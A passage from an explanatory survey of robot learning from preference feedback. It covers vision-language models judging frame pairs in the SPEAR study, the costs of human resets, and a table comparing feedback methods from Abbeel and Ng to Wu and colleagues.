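Each figure is an average of five training runs, and on the last two tasks the results varied so much between runs that lists may not be better. Picking the best of three list lengths after seeing the results also favours lists. Lists didn't clearly save requests. With 728 requests to the model, pairs and lists did about equally well on the drawer task. With 182 requests for lists of three, success fell to 49%, and one of the five robots never succeeded.

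### Machines as judges

A vision-language model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, but its accuracy depends on how different the images look. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on pairs of frames from recordings of robot tasks. The models could leave a pair unanswered.

| Frames apart | Declined | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 76% | 61.5% |
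| 6 to 10 | 71% | 84.9% |
| 11 to 20 | 67% | 97.1% |
| 21 to 30 | 48% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28% | 99.7% |

Their overall accuracy was 92.3%, but both frames in a pair came from the same demonstration, with one further along than the other. Choosing between two different failed attempts is probably harder.

The learner in *SPEAR* weights each question's expected information gain by the predicted probability that the model will answer, to avoid wasting questions. On the drawer task, it reached a 30% success rate with 960 questions, while an earlier method that chose questions at random needed 1,640. Across six simulated tasks, the full method succeeded in 89% of attempts and the earlier one in 65%. Part of that improvement came from a rough reward function, also written by a vision-language model, that guided the robot at the start.

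Wu and colleagues then trained a real robot arm to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball. A model answered all the questions, but a person had to put the object back after every attempt. Learning to open the drawer took 18,200 steps, with 50 steps per attempt, so the person did this about 364 times. At one second per step and five seconds between attempts, somebody had to stay near the robot for more than five and a half hours. The model answered 720 questions, which would have taken a person about 48 minutes at the speed of Christiano's contractors. Using the model saved that time, but not the longer time spent on resets, which a human judge would also have needed.

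Machine judges need other preparation. Katkuri and colleagues wrote a description of each goal, chose camera positions and made the simulated robot transparent so that it wouldn't block the view. They needed several attempts to find tasks and camera angles that worked, and grasping tasks were especially difficult. In their preliminary tests, a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policies. Wu and colleagues, however, used a model of that size successfully on their real robot.

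In both projects, the questions were about single images, which can show whether a drawer is open but not whether the robot opened it smoothly. A model also has no way to determine how close a particular person wants a robot to come to her wheelchair. Shankar and colleagues used language models to turn participants' comments into rules for the robot, but the participants still had to provide the comments.

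### The methods side by side

The tasks behind the figures in this table differ greatly in difficulty, so a shorter time doesn't necessarily mean a more efficient method.

| Method | What the expert must know | Where runs or clips start | Time or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | how to perform the task | where her own runs started | 2 minutes of driving per style |
| Jain and colleagues | how to improve a proposed run | at the start of the task | 5.5 minutes per task |
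| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | which whole run is better, from memory | usually the same place each time | 2 to 30 answers, mostly from programs |
| Wilson and colleagues | what a good policy would do from any state shown | the same state for both clips, drawn from the designer's distribution | about 15 to 20 answers on the two balancing tasks, from a program |
| Christiano and colleagues | which clip looks better, often with written rules | states the learner has reached, usually different for each clip | 30 minutes to 5 hours |
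| Ibarz and colleagues | how to play, and which clip looks better | states the learner has reached, after imitating the expert | 3 to 9 games, plus 1.5 to 9 hours if people answer all the comparisons |
| Brown and colleagues | which whole run is better | where the recorded runs start | a ranking of 12 runs in Atari, or up to 66 comparisons |
| Torne and colleagues | which whole run is better on each quality | at the start of the task, with objects in varying positions | 239 to 325 pairs per real task, with several answers each |
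| Shankar and colleagues | how to describe what she likes and dislikes | one recorded task, shown in phases | about 6 minutes of viewing and commenting |
| Wu and colleagues | how to describe the goal in words | the same arrangement, restored by hand | about 4 to 5.5 hours beside the real robot |
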